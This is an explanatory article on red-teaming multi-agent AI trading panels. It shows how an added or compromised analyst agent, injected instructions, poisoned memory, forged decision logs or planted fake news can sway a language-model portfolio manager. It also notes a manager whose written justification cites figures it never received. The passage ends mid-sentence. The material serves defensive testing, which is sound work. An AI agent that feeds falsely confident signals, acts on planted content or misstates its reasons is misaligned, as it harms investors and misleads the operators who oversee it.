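# How one malicious agent can distort the decision of a multi-agent AI portfolio manager

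## How a panel of AI analysts produces one trading decision, and how a hostile agent enters

A multi-agent AI portfolio manager is a trading system that divides the work of an investment firm among several programs, each built on a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Some of these programs, called analyst agents, each study one kind of evidence about a stock, such as company accounts, news or past prices. Each analyst reports a signal, which is either a label (BUY, HOLD or SELL) or a number from -1 (sell) to +1 (buy). In many designs, each analyst also reports a stated confidence, which is how certain it claims to be of its signal. A final component, the portfolio manager, combines the signals into one decision using a method called the aggregation rule.

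Designers build panels partly in the hope that the members will correct one another. Zhao, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaAgents*, expect debate among analysts to reduce hallucination, the tendency of language models to invent facts. This hope depends on every member trying to get the answer right. A hostile agent is a member whose output an attacker controls. Its simplest attack is to send an extreme signal with very high stated confidence whenever the attacker wants a trade. A stated confidence of 95% looks the same whether it comes from a hostile agent or an honest one. How far the signal moves the decision depends on the aggregation rule and on the panel size n, the number of honest analysts.

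### One decision, from data to order

The path is easy to follow in ai-hedge-fund because the project's code is open source. *ai-hedge-fund 6) Portfolio Management Agent* (Tasker_Jang, 2025), a developer's walkthrough in Korean, quotes the code as it stood in March 2025. Some of the analysts imitate famous investors such as Ben Graham and Bill Ackman, while others cover a field such as company fundamentals. Each analyst writes its result for each stock into a shared record. A risk management agent adds the current price and the remaining position limit, which is how much more money the fund may put into that stock. The program divides the limit by the price to get a maximum number of shares.

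The program then copies the signal and the stated confidence from every entry in the record except the risk manager's, leaving out the analysts' reasoning. The portfolio manager, itself a language model, receives each agent's name with these two values, along with the price, the maximum number of shares and the fund's cash and holdings. It replies with an action, a quantity, its own confidence from 0 to 100 and a written reason. The possible actions are buy, sell, hold, short (sell borrowed shares, betting on a fall) and cover (buy them back).

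Leaving out the analysts' reasoning gives a hostile analyst no room for a persuasive argument, but it also gives the manager nothing to check. An analyst can report a sell signal at 95 without explaining why. A tester should not treat the manager's own written reason as a reliable record of what influenced the decision. In a sample output that Tasker_Jang prints, the manager justifies buying Apple by its high return on equity and reasonable price-earnings ratio, yet neither figure is among the inputs in the quoted code. The sample may only illustrate the format.

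The risk check is also weaker than it looks. The maximum number of shares is calculated with ordinary arithmetic, but the manager then receives this limit as one of the trading rules in its prompt, the written instructions given to the model. The program requires the quantity in the manager's reply to be a whole number, but it doesn't compare that quantity with the limit in any of the quoted steps.

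The decision does not lead to a real order, and the project has changed a good deal since March 2025. The documentation for version 2.1.0 of *AI Hedge Fund* describes a rebuild that turns the investor agents into pluggable "alpha models" and will eventually let users opt in to live running. Version 2.5.0 offers backtests, which replay a strategy over past prices, and paper trading, which uses real market days and fake money. Before a paper-trading run, the user sees and approves the exact decision, and there is a kill switch. The documentation for both versions covers installation and use but not what the models pass to the decision step. Anyone testing a current release has to trace that in the code, because the March 2025 hand-off is evidence only about the older design.

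### Who combines the signals

Tauric Research's *TradingAgents*, another open-source design, puts more stages between analyst and decision. Its fundamental, sentiment and technical analysts write reports, which bullish and bearish researchers then debate. A trader drafts a proposal, a risk team assesses it, and a portfolio manager approves or rejects the trade. Approved trades go to a simulated exchange. A hostile analyst here writes prose instead of filling in two fields. Other agents restate that prose before the manager decides, so the original claim may weaken, or it may look like the shared view of several agents.

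AlphaAgents, by a team at the asset manager BlackRock, has no deciding manager. Three analyst agents, covering fundamentals, news sentiment and valuation, each say BUY or SELL. A coordinating agent, instructed that no agent can decide for the group, gives each analyst at least two turns, and the discussion runs until they agree. Stated confidence has no formal weight. Zhao and colleagues gave every selected stock an equal share of the portfolio and left weighting by confidence to future work. People can read the logged discussion and override the result. A hostile agent on such a panel can argue its case, but it can also block the decision by refusing to agree, which a lone dissenter in a majority vote cannot do.

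The most important question for a tester is how much of the combining step is fixed in advance. A manager that computes a formula, such as a mean weighted by stated confidence, always gives the same decision for the same signals, so anyone who knows the formula can calculate one agent's influence without running the system. A manager that is a language model reading reports does not combine them by a fixed rule. Its decision can vary between identical runs and may depend on the reports' order, their wording or the name attached to each, so a tester needs many runs to measure its sensitivity to one hostile signal. A plain vote needs no manager. Each label counts once, stated confidence is ignored, and the hostile agent's vote is pivotal, meaning it changes the outcome, only when the other votes are evenly or nearly evenly split.

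Real designs mix these. Quorai's *multi-agent trading sandbox*, a study project that places no real orders, sorts its agents into six schools of investment thought and weights the signals within each school by conviction. A moderator points out disagreements between the schools before a portfolio manager decides. Because the weights depend on conviction, an agent that always claims complete certainty gets the maximum weight within its school unless something else caps it.

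### Four kinds of access

An attacker can influence the decision by adding a new agent, compromising an existing one, planting false content for an honest agent to read, or compromising the manager. Published work often calls all of these "attacks", which causes much of the confusion over whether a system is robust.

To add an agent, the attacker must be able to change the panel's membership. This is easy in the March 2025 code of ai-hedge-fund, because the program accepts every entry in the shared record, whatever its name. Anyone who can write an entry can add an analyst and choose the name that the manager sees beside its signal. The pluggable models in later versions suggest another route, in which a user installs an attractive model from a stranger. Either way, all n honest analysts remain, and the panel grows to n + 1.

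An attacker can compromise an existing analyst by taking control of something that shapes its output. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, a review of 15 academic trading designs, list injected instructions, misuse of the agent's tools and false entries in its memory as ways to do this. The panel loses an honest member and gains a hostile one, which inherits whatever standing the honest one had. On a three-analyst panel like AlphaAgents, a compromised analyst makes up a third of the panel, whereas an added agent would make up a quarter. If the compromised agent is the sentiment analyst, the panel also loses its only reader of news.

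Planting false content requires much less of the attacker. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) assumes an attacker who can only post text in public places where the trading agent's news pipeline will collect it. The attacker knows nothing about the agent's instructions or model and cannot access its code. The attacker also cannot choose the signal, because an honest analyst reads the false story and reports whatever signal and confidence it would give if the story were true, which may be a mild SELL or no signal. But if several analysts read the same feed, a single post can move several signals at once. How many depends on how the designer has distributed the data. In AlphaAgents, only the sentiment analyst receives news, though the others hear about it in the debate.

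An attacker can compromise the manager by controlling its instructions, its memory or the software itself. The attacker then writes the decision, so neither the aggregation rule nor the number of honest analysts protects it. In the older ai-hedge-fund, an attacker with write access to the whole shared record could come close to this without touching the manager, by changing the risk manager's entry, which contains the price and share limit the manager relies on. An attacker could also tamper with the package that users install. PyPI, the public index that distributes the software, shows no provenance (a verifiable record of who built the package and how) for version 2.5.0 of *AI Hedge Fund*. This is not evidence of tampering, but users cannot rule it out from the index alone.

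A claim of robustness means little unless it specifies the kind of access the attacker has, because results for one kind are a poor guide to the others. Even an excellent news filter can't stop a compromised analyst, since the attacker writes the analyst's signal after the news has been filtered. A rule for combining signals may barely change its decision in response to one extreme signal, but change it substantially when a false story has turned four honest analysts in the same direction. Results differ even for a single trading agent. In their false-news study, Wang and Saxena changed the agent's decision in 14% of attempts with injected instructions and in 62% with fabricated news.

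### What 15 published designs check

Wang and Saxena's review examines whether designers have planned for any of this. They started from 127 candidate papers and kept the 15 that describe a distinct trading system in enough detail to rate. The 15 include TradingAgents but not ai-hedge-fund or AlphaAgents. Two human experts rated each design on the controls its paper describes.

None of the 15 papers describes a system that both records where a news item came from and requires a second source to confirm it. Seven earned no credit for resisting false information. The other eight earned partial credit, two because their systems work on curated or simulated inputs and six because their systems combine signals in a structured way, such as voting, ranking or debate. The reviewers credited those six for having an aggregation step but did not test whether it withstands a hostile signal.

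The rating for trust between agents covers whether a system can detect malicious coordination, isolate a compromised agent and contain the harm. Six designs, including TradingAgents, received a high-risk rating and seven a medium one. The two low-risk designs, FinRobot and Alpha-GPT 2.0, received that rating because they have no connection to live trading, and they too lack an active defence. The rating is broader than the attack discussed here because it includes harm that a compromised agent does to the wider market. It also assumes that the attacker has compromised an existing agent, so it doesn't cover a hostile agent newly added to the panel.

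Seven of the 15 designs have released code, which contains some concrete examples of weaknesses. In StockAgent, a simulated market, every agent's forum post goes unfiltered into the next day's instructions for all the others. ContestTrade extracts program code from a model's reply and runs it on the operator's machine, so an injected headline could give an attacker control of the whole system. TradingAgents appends model-written text to a log of past decisions, and that text can imitate the marker that separates entries. An attacker could therefore forge a past decision, and the lesson supposedly learned from it, for later runs to read. In the last two cases, an attacker who starts with only a public post may gain much deeper access, which a test that stops at the first changed signal would miss.

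None of the seven releases enforces a stop-loss (an automatic sale once losses reach a set level) or a position limit outside the language model. Ratings of the papers and the code often differ, matching on 39 of 63. QuantAgent's release, for example, lacks both the risk agent and the stop-loss that its paper describes, so it helps to ask for the code when judging a robustness claim. The ratings are imperfect because a language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did much of the code labelling, and its three runs agreed on 56 of the 63 ratings. In the paper-level ratings, a control counts as missing if the paper shows no evidence of it, and developers may have added it to a running system since.

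### Real money and real incidents

AI agents trade with real money in 2026. Robinhood, a US retail broker, has a trial service that lets customers connect outside AI agents to their accounts, and Wang and Saxena report in their false-news study that Interactive Brokers and Public.com have followed. They write that Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026, and they name Composer and RockAlpha as services where such agents manage real capital. All of this is second-hand, and the figures don't show how many accounts use a group of analysts reporting to a manager rather than a single model.

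The panel designs themselves are further from live trading. Tauric Research describes TradingAgents as a research framework, and none of the seven code releases in the review can send orders to a broker. Anyone can connect such a system to a brokerage account, but they would have to build that connection themselves. BlackRock's researchers tested AlphaAgents on past prices of 15 technology stocks. TradingAgents had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, the code-sharing site, by October 2026, but stars measure interest rather than money at risk. Professional investors also use agents without having a panel decide trades. According to *Ram AI’s quest to build an agentic multi-strat*, the Swiss firm Ram Active Investments created six of the seven strategies in one of its funds with help from agentic AI. That shows how the strategies were designed but not who places the orders.

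Wang and Saxena replay four real incidents against trading models, all of them hoaxes. In 2000, a fake press release cost the company Emulex $2.2 billion of market value within 16 minutes. In 2013, the Associated Press's hijacked Twitter account falsely reported explosions at the White House. The other two are a fake Eli Lilly tweet in 2022 and a false report of an explosion at the Pentagon in 2023. These are precedents for planted content, but none involved a hostile agent on an AI trading panel. The evidence for that attack comes from experiments. The lack of such a case among these incidents is weak reassurance, because a bad signal followed by a losing trade looks like an ordinary mistake, and an operator who has not kept each analyst's signals cannot tell the difference afterwards.

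## Calculating how far one agent can move the decision

Simple arithmetic is enough to calculate a hostile agent's influence on the result of a fixed formula. A language model acting as manager may depart from any formula, but a tester can still compare its behaviour with the calculated result.

In this example, a panel's honest analysts send signals that average +0.2, each with a stated confidence of 0.6. The system buys if the combined signal is above +0.05, sells if it is below -0.05 and holds in between, so without an attack it buys. A hostile agent then joins the panel and sends a signal of -1 with a stated confidence of 1.0.

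### One more signal in a mean

Suppose first that the manager takes the plain mean. If n honest signals have the mean m, their sum is nm. A further signal x changes the sum to nm + x and the count to n + 1, so the new mean is (nm + x)/(n + 1). Subtracting the old mean leaves the shift that the extra signal causes:

shift in the plain mean = (x - m)/(n + 1)

In the example, the numerator is -1.2, the change from +0.2 to -1. With three honest analysts, the shift is -1.2/4, or -0.30. This moves the mean from +0.20 to -0.10, so the system sells a stock it would otherwise have bought.

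A manager that weights signals by stated confidence multiplies each signal by its weight, adds up the results and divides by the total weight. Let W be the total weight of the honest analysts, m their weighted mean and w the hostile agent's weight. The new mean is (Wm + wx)/(W + w), and subtracting m gives:

shift in the weighted mean = w(x - m)/(W + w)

With three honest analysts at 0.6, W is 1.8 and w is 1.0. The shift is -1.2/2.8, or -0.43, so the combined signal falls to -0.23. The table gives the shift and the combined signal for larger panels.

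| Honest analysts (n) | Plain mean after the attack | Decision | Confidence-weighted mean after the attack | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | -0.10 | SELL | -0.23 | SELL |
| 5 | 0.00 | HOLD | -0.10 | SELL |
| 10 | +0.09 | BUY | +0.03 | HOLD |
| 20 | +0.14 | BUY | +0.11 | BUY |

Solving for n gives the exact cut-offs. Under the plain mean, the system sells with up to three honest analysts, holds with four to seven, and buys with eight or more. Under the weighted mean, it sells with up to six, holds with seven to eleven, and buys with twelve or more.

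Those cut-offs depend heavily on how far the honest mean lies above the buying threshold. Under the plain mean, a BUY survives only if n + 1 is greater than (m - x)/(m - 0.05). For an honest mean of +0.2, that ratio is 8. For +0.06, which is barely a BUY, it is 106, so no panel of realistic size would protect the decision. For +0.8 it is 2.4, so two honest analysts are enough. A claim that a system "withstands one hostile agent with ten analysts" is therefore of little use without knowing how close the tested decisions were to the threshold.

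An attack can also have a large effect without changing the label. If the system sizes its orders in proportion to the combined signal, the attack with ten analysts and a plain mean leaves the decision at BUY but cuts the order by 55%. With twenty analysts, it cuts the order by 29% under the plain mean and by 46% under confidence weighting. An attacker can also increase the order: with ten analysts, a hostile signal of +1 raises the plain mean to +0.27 and the order by 36%. A test that records only BUY, HOLD and SELL would count all of these as failed attacks.

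### The price of honest doubt

With five honest analysts at a confidence of 0.6, the hostile agent is one member in six but holds a quarter of the weight because it reports no doubt. Its share grows if the honest analysts become less sure and report this accurately. Ten analysts at a confidence of 0.3 have the same total weight as five at 0.6, so the attack turns their BUY into a SELL. If the ten had a confidence of 0.6, the decision under attack would be HOLD.

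Both formulas also assume that the software enforces the scales. If the program accepts a signal of -10, that one signal pulls the plain mean of twenty honest analysts down to -0.29. A confidence of 100 on a scale meant to run from 0 to 1 brings the weighted mean to -0.93 against ten honest analysts, so the hostile agent effectively makes the decision. Mixed scales could produce the same result by accident, so a tester should first check what the program does with out-of-range values.

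### Replacing an analyst instead of adding one

When an attacker compromises an existing analyst, the attacker's signal x replaces that analyst's honest signal y, and the plain mean of the n signals shifts by (x - y)/n. The shift therefore depends on which analyst the attacker controls.

Suppose five honest analysts send signals of -0.2, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, which again average 0.2. Adding an agent that sends -1 lowers the mean to 0, a HOLD. If the attacker instead compromises the most optimistic analyst, -1 replaces 0.6 and the mean falls to -0.12, a SELL. Compromising the analyst who sent -0.2 lowers the mean less than adding an agent does, because it also removes a negative signal. The mean is then 0.04, just inside HOLD.

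For a weighted mean, the simplest method is to remove the compromised analyst from both W and m and then apply the formula for an added agent. Removing the analyst at 0.6 leaves four with a mean of 0.1 and a total weight of 2.4, and the hostile signal moves the result to -0.22. On a large panel, it makes little difference whether the hostile agent replaces an average analyst or is added to the panel. With ten analysts at +0.2, replacement gives a plain mean of +0.08 and addition gives +0.09.

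### Medians and trimmed means

The median is the middle value when the signals are sorted, or the midpoint of the two middle values if there is an even number of signals. A trimmed mean drops a fixed number of values from each end and averages the rest. For the five signals above, the median and the mean trimmed by one value at each end are both 0.2.

After the attack, the six signals in order are -1, -0.2, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. The median is 0.15, halfway between 0.1 and 0.2. The trimmed mean leaves out -1 and 0.6 and averages the other four, which gives 0.1. The system still buys under either rule, whereas it would hold under the plain mean.

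The attack still lowers the trimmed mean even though trimming removes the hostile value. Trimming now removes -1 instead of -0.2 at the bottom, so -0.2 counts, and it removes the optimistic 0.6 at the top. But the attacker no longer gains anything by exaggerating. A hostile signal of -0.3 would have had the same effect on the trimmed mean as -1, and any value of 0.1 or below would have brought the median to 0.15.

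Statisticians plot this as a curve showing how much a result changes as one added value moves further out. Lecture slides from Stanford University's *STATS 205* (2016) show that the curve for the mean has no bound, while the curve for the median soon flattens. *Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1973), a survey of methods that tolerate bad data, re-examines ten measured differences between two sleeping drugs, which textbooks had long treated as well-behaved data. Nine of them average 1.24 and the tenth is 4.6. The tenth raises the mean by 3.36/10, to 1.58, as the formula for an added value predicts. The median is 1.3 with or without the tenth value.

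The median is a poor defence, however, when the honest analysts disagree. Suppose they send -0.6, -0.4, 0.2, 0.8 and 1.0. The mean, the median and the trimmed mean are all 0.2, as before. Adding -1 moves the mean and the trimmed mean to 0, a HOLD, but the median falls to -0.1, halfway between 0.2 and -0.4, and the system sells. How far the median can move depends on the gaps between the middle signals, so a tester needs to see those signals as well as the average.

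### Breakdown points

*The Breakdown Point* (Davies and Gather, 2007) defines the breakdown point for a sample of n values as the smallest fraction an attacker would have to replace to push the result arbitrarily far. For a plain or confidence-weighted mean, one value is enough, so the breakdown point is 1/n, which approaches zero as the panel grows. For the median, the attacker needs (n + 1)/2 values, rounded down, which is three out of five. As n grows, this fraction approaches one half, the highest limit possible for any rule where adding a constant to every signal adds the same constant to the result. Hampel gives the breakdown point of a trimmed mean as the fraction trimmed at each end.

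These figures count replaced values. *Inequalities Relating Addition and Replacement Type Finite Sample Breakdown Points* (Serfling, 2009) compares them with the figures for added values. Breaking the median of five honest signals takes five added values, or half of the resulting ten, but only three replaced values, or 60% of the original five. The two percentages converge as samples grow, and Serfling considers them interchangeable for practical purposes. The difference still matters on a panel of five, because the attacker must either add five agents or compromise three existing ones.

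A trading signal cannot go arbitrarily far, since it is limited to the range from -1 to +1. Davies and Gather acknowledge that a bounded range causes difficulty for the definition of the breakdown point. For a trading panel, it is more useful to know how many hostile agents it takes to change the decision, which can be far fewer than the breakdown point suggests. The next table adds hostile agents to the five signals -0.2, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. Its last column ignores the limits at -1 and +1.

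| Rule | Result with one hostile agent added | Decision | Hostile agents needed for a SELL | Hostile agents needed for breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence-weighted mean | -0.10 | SELL | 1 | 1 |
| Plain mean | 0.00 | HOLD | 2 | 1 |
| Mean trimmed by one at each end | +0.10 | BUY | 2 | 2 |
| Median | +0.15 | BUY | 4 | 5 |

The same idea applies to a majority vote, although its result is not a number. To dictate the outcome even when all the honest voters agree, the attacker must outnumber them. If a median or a vote is weighted by stated confidence, the attacker needs half of the weight instead of half of the members, and one agent can supply that if confidence has no cap.

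Filters that remove outliers have breakdown points too. A common measure of spread is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the values from their median. Davies and Gather give a sample of eleven values, five of them identical, in which changing one value reduces this measure to zero. A filter that rejects any signal more than a few deviations from the median would then reject every signal that differs from the median. Analysts that report round numbers such as 0.5 could easily produce this many ties, and a hostile agent could then remove honest dissenters by sending an ordinary signal.

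### When one vote decides

In a plain majority vote, the hostile agent's chances depend on how often its vote is pivotal. Suppose the panel has an even number of analysts, each votes BUY with probability p and SELL otherwise, and no vote depends on another. For any particular half of the panel, the chance that it votes BUY while the other half votes SELL is p^(n/2) × (1 - p)^(n/2). Multiplying by the number of ways to choose half of the panel gives the chance of a tie:

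chance of a tie = C(n, n/2) × p^(n/2) × (1 - p)^(n/2)

Four analysts can split two against two in six ways, so if p is 60%, the chance of an even split is 6 × 0.36 × 0.16, or about 35%.

| Honest analysts (n) | Each 50% likely to vote BUY | Each 60% likely | Each 80% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 38% | 35% | 15% |
| 10 | 25% | 20% | 2.6% |
| 20 | 18% | 12% | 0.2% |

The column for 50% is the traditional starting point. According to *LS Penrose's limit theorem*, Lionel Penrose was the first to define a voter's power, in 1946, as the probability of being able to influence the decision, assuming that everyone else votes independently and is equally likely to vote either way. For independent voters who share the same p, 50% is also the worst case.

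How strongly the analysts agree matters as much as how many there are. Four analysts who each favour BUY 80% of the time tie less often than ten who each favour it 60% of the time. Adding analysts who have little idea about the stock therefore makes a vote safer only slowly.

The effect of an added hostile vote also depends on the rule for ties. If a tie means HOLD, one added SELL vote can turn a HOLD into a SELL on an even panel. On an odd panel, it can turn a one-vote BUY majority into a tie, which means HOLD. With five analysts at 60%, the chance of this is also 35%. The added vote can never turn a BUY into a SELL, but a compromised analyst can, because switching an existing vote from BUY to SELL changes the margin by two. A 3-2 majority for BUY then becomes a 3-2 majority for SELL.

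*The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power* (Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx, 2002) settles ties by a coin flip and defines a voter's power as the change in the probability of an outcome when that voter switches sides and all other votes stay the same. Comparing a clean run with an attacked run is similar, except that the clean run has no hostile vote at all. When the number of honest analysts is even, their votes can tie, and the coin would already have produced a SELL in half of those ties. With four analysts at 60%, the honest votes tie in 35% of cases, so the hostile agent would change the decision in about 17% of cases.

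### HOLD votes and weighted votes

Real analysts can also vote HOLD. Suppose the program ignores HOLD votes and compares BUY with SELL. Let each of four analysts vote HOLD 40% of the time and otherwise vote BUY 60% of the time and SELL 40%, as before. The BUY and SELL votes now tie in 24% of cases, down from 35%. But abstentions also make one-vote majorities possible on an even panel. BUY leads by exactly one vote in another 24% of cases, where the hostile agent can force a tie. Altogether, the hostile agent can change the decision in 48% of cases.

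In about one case in 40, all four honest analysts vote HOLD and the hostile agent's SELL is the only vote that counts. Requiring at least three of the five members to vote SELL would prevent this. It would not help when the honest votes split 2-2, because the hostile agent then supplies the third vote.

The effect of weights is harder to calculate in a vote than in a mean. Gelman and colleagues describe four voters with weights of 12, 9, 6 and 2. Any two of the first three make a majority, so those three have equal power despite their different weights, and the fourth has none. A small change in a hostile agent's weight may therefore leave its power unchanged or change it greatly.

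In the running example, each honest vote has a weight of 0.6 and the hostile vote has a weight of 1.0. If the number of honest analysts is odd, a one-vote BUY majority has a net weight of 0.6, so the hostile agent can change the decision to SELL. In an unweighted vote, it could only force a tie, which results in HOLD. If the honest analysts' confidence falls to 0.4, the hostile agent can also overturn a two-vote majority. With ten analysts at 60%, this raises the chance that it can force a SELL the panel would not otherwise have chosen from 20% to 45%.

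### Votes that move together

Independence is the weakest assumption in these calculations. Gelman and colleagues tested it against US presidential elections. If voters were independent coin flips, the typical percentage margin in a state would shrink with the square root of the number of voters, and the margin among a million voters would usually be no more than about a tenth of a percentage point. In state results from 1960 to 2000, margins shrank far more slowly, roughly with the number of voters to the power 0.16. Giving every voter the same probability other than 50% does not fix the model, which still predicts far too little variation. A realistic model has to let voters' probabilities differ and move together.

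Analyst agents may vote alike because, for example, they share an underlying model or a news feed. This can make ties more or less common. Twenty analysts who vote independently, each with an 80% chance of voting BUY on every stock, tie in 0.2% of cases. Suppose instead that the evidence is clear on two thirds of stocks and balanced on the rest. If each analyst has a 95% chance of voting BUY on the clear stocks and a 50% chance on the balanced ones, the average is still 80%, but the panel ties in about 6% of cases. An attacker who can recognise the balanced stocks can attack only on those.

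Correlation can also make ties rarer. If each of twenty analysts has a 90% chance of voting a given way on half of the stocks and a 30% chance on the other half, they tie in 1.5% of cases. If they voted independently with the average chance of 60% on every stock, they would tie in 12%. This does not make the panel safe in general, because the analysts may agree only because they share an input that an attacker can falsify.

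Average agreement is therefore not enough to estimate a hostile agent's chances. A tester should also record how often clean runs end in a tie or a one-vote margin. *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive (2024)* gives a bound by the philosopher Toby Ord that can serve as a rough check. If the probability distribution of the vote share has a single peak and the result is not a foregone conclusion, the chance that one vote decides it cannot be much lower than one in the number of voters, or around 5% for twenty analysts. The 0.2% in the table is possible only because twenty independent analysts, each with an 80% chance of voting BUY, almost always produce a BUY.

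### What the Byzantine bound covers

Claims about robust multi-agent systems sometimes appeal to a different threshold, from the theory of distributed computing. A Byzantine participant is one that may behave in any way. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) shows that a group using ordinary messages can guarantee agreement despite f such participants only if it has at least 3f + 1 members in total, so tolerating one requires a group of at least four.

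The reason is that a traitor can tell different people different things. Suppose there are two lieutenants, and the commander orders the first to attack, but the second reports an order to retreat. The first lieutenant cannot tell whether the commander sent conflicting orders or the second lieutenant is lying. With a third lieutenant, each lieutenant can tell the others what order it received and follow the majority. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant has two true reports against one false one. If the commander is the traitor, the three lieutenants share the same three reports and reach the same conclusion.

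The proof that 3f + 1 participants are enough assumes that every message arrives unaltered, that the receiver knows who sent it and that the receiver can detect a missing message. The basic version also assumes that everyone can contact everyone else directly. If participants sign their messages and nobody can forge a signature, the loyal participants can agree however many traitors there are. The March 2025 code of ai-hedge-fund did not meet even the basic assumptions, because its manager could not identify the sender of a signal.

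In many panels, every analyst sends one signal to one manager, so nobody receives a conflicting copy and the problem does not arise. The bound matters when analysts message one another separately in a debate, or when several copies of the manager must reach the same decision.

Even where the guarantee applies, it ensures that the honest agents agree, not that their decision is correct. Three honest analysts and one hostile agent meet the bound's minimum of four participants. The honest analysts can follow the procedure perfectly and agree that the four signals are +0.2, +0.2, +0.2 and -1. The plain mean of those signals is -0.10, so they also agree to sell. Lamport and colleagues state that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values and that their method ensures only that every processor uses the same value. They recommend several separate sources for important inputs. Their case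 for majority voting also assumes that all working processors produce the same output from the same input, but honest analysts who study different evidence will disagree.

Lamport and colleagues argue that under majority voting, a few traitors can affect the decision only when the loyal generals are almost equally divided, "in which case neither decision could be called bad". That is reasonable for a single battle, but a trading system makes the same kind of decision repeatedly. An attacker who sways every close decision in a direction known in advance can trade before the system does, even if each decision looks defensible by itself.

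## Designing a test that adds one hostile agent

Because a language-model manager may not follow any formula, a tester has to run the system with and without the hostile agent and compare the decisions. The test should run on an offline copy with saved market data, no broker connection, and the same models, instructions and settings as the system in use.

### From the threat to paired decisions

The tester first writes down what access the attacker has, which decision the attacker wants, and which fields the attacker controls. In this example, the attacker adds one member to the panel, wants a SELL, and controls only that member's signal and stated confidence. Fixing the target decision in advance prevents the tester from later counting any change in the decision as a success.

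The next step is to record clean decisions for a set of stocks and days. The log should contain each analyst's signal and stated confidence, the exact text the manager received, and the resulting order. *Contagion on the Trading Floor* (Sua, Dong and colleagues, 2026) requires such a complete log from every run, so that anyone can replay the run without calling the models again.

The tester then adds the hostile agent's entry to the saved signals and runs the manager again. The honest signals come from the log, so the new entry is the only difference in what the manager reads. This shortcut fails if the analysts read one another's messages, as they do in AlphaAgents, because a hostile message could change the honest signals too. In that case the tester has to rerun the whole panel on the saved evidence, and any tool the agents call must return the same answer to the same request. *How Consistent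 Are LLM Agents?* (2026) used simulated tools with this property, so that any difference between runs came from the model.

Finally, the tester pairs each attacked decision with the clean decision for the same stock and day. Both must come from the same system. Wang and Saxena first scored three multi-agent designs against a single agent's clean decisions, then rescored the same logs against each design's own clean decisions. Rescoring raised the measured success rate against a debating panel from 74.5% to 83.5%.

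### Changing one setting at a time

Panel size, signal and stated confidence each need their own series of runs. If the tester raises the signal and the confidence together, nobody can tell which one changed the manager's decision.

The confidence series also helps show which rule the manager follows. Suppose five honest analysts each report +0.2 with a confidence of 0.6, and the buy and sell thresholds are the same as before. Under a confidence-weighted mean, a hostile signal of -1 leaves the decision at BUY if its confidence is 0.1, but changes it to HOLD at 0.6 and SELL at 1.0. Under a plain mean, the decision is HOLD at every confidence. After the separate series, the tester should try some combinations of signal and confidence, because a manager might ignore high confidence in a mild signal but respond to it in an extreme one.

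Panel size is harder to vary on its own, because extra analysts bring extra evidence. A panel of ten might resist an attack better than a panel of five because the five added analysts are better informed. One solution is to build a pool of ten analysts, draw smaller panels from it at random, and do a separate run without the attack for each panel.

### Controls for the added member

Adding any agent, even an honest one, changes the panel. The prompt gets longer, the average has another term, and a tied vote may no longer be tied. The tester therefore repeats the run three times, each time replacing the hostile agent with a different harmless or weakened addition. The table shows how each addition would affect a confidence-weighted mean, starting from the same five analysts.

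| Added member | Signal | Stated confidence | Combined signal | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest agent | +0.2 | 0.6 | +0.20 | BUY |
| Neutral agent | 0 | 1.0 | +0.15 | BUY |
| Extreme signal, low confidence | -1 | 0.1 | +0.16 | BUY |
| Hostile agent | -1 | 1.0 | -0.10 | SELL |

The honest agent is a real analyst that studies the evidence, so its signal will vary from stock to stock. If adding it changes the decision nearly as often as adding the hostile agent does, the panel is unstable, and the attack itself explains few of the changes.

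The neutral agent differs from the hostile one only in its signal, so the tester can use it to rule out the possibility that any confident extra entry changes the decision, whatever its direction. Adding a neutral agent can still change the decision. If three honest analysts average +0.06, a neutral signal lowers the plain mean to +0.045 and turns a BUY into a HOLD. The tester should report such changes as the effect of adding a member.

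Sending the extreme signal with low confidence tests whether stated confidence affects the manager's decision. If it produces as many SELL decisions as the same signal sent with full confidence, the manager is responding to the signal alone, and capping confidence would not help.

Rerunning the clean system is a weaker control. Wang and Saxena did this 150 times and saw no change in the action or the quantity, which rules out random variation as the cause of their results. They acknowledge that it does not rule out an effect of adding a block of text. They got better evidence by keeping the block and removing only the cues that made it credible, such as a named source. This cut the success rate of one false story from 100% to 0%.

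An attacker with no consistent direction is another useful control. Sua and colleagues compared an attacker that posted only bearish messages with one that chose bullish or bearish at random. With GPT-4o-mini, the random posts raised the social-media analyst's average forecast by 0.08 to 0.28, depending on how many it read. With a Qwen model, they lowered it by 0.34 to 0.52. The bearish posts had a much larger effect, but a tester who ran only those would have attributed the whole shift to their being bearish.

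The test should also control for the order of the reports, because a language model may give extra weight to whatever it reads first or last. If the hostile report always comes last, the tester can't separate the effect of its position from the effect of its content. The tester should choose a random position for it in each decision, put the control agents' reports in that same position, and keep the honest reports in the same order throughout. In *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, Na, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran their debate between a bullish and a bearish researcher in both orders and averaged the results.

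### How presentation changes the result

A test can make its attack too conspicuous. Wang and Saxena gave four models the same false news in two forms. In the labelled form, the false item followed the real news and was marked as adversarial. In the blended form, it came first and looked like any other headline. Each model faced 12 false stories for each of three stocks, three times each, for a total of 108 decisions per form. The table shows how often the action changed.

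| Model | Labelled | Blended |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

A tester who had used only the labelled form would have concluded that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. The two forms differed in the item's position as well as its marker, so the comparison can't be used to tell which mattered. Testing all four combinations of marker and position would separate their effects. The rates are also specific to these stories, which Wang and Saxena chose because they worked best against their main trading agent, run on GPT-4o-mini.

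A name such as "test_attacker", an extra field or an unusual number format could label an analyst as hostile. The hostile analyst's entry should look exactly like an honest one unless the threat being tested involves a visible difference.

A test can also accidentally make the attack easier. Two of Wang and Saxena's false stories referred only to "this company", and the test software placed them beside the right stock. An attacker posting publicly couldn't rely on that, so the researchers repeated the attack with the stock named. Both versions succeeded every time.

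### Measures and their denominators

Na and colleagues define the attack success rate using only the decisions that the attack could still turn into its target:

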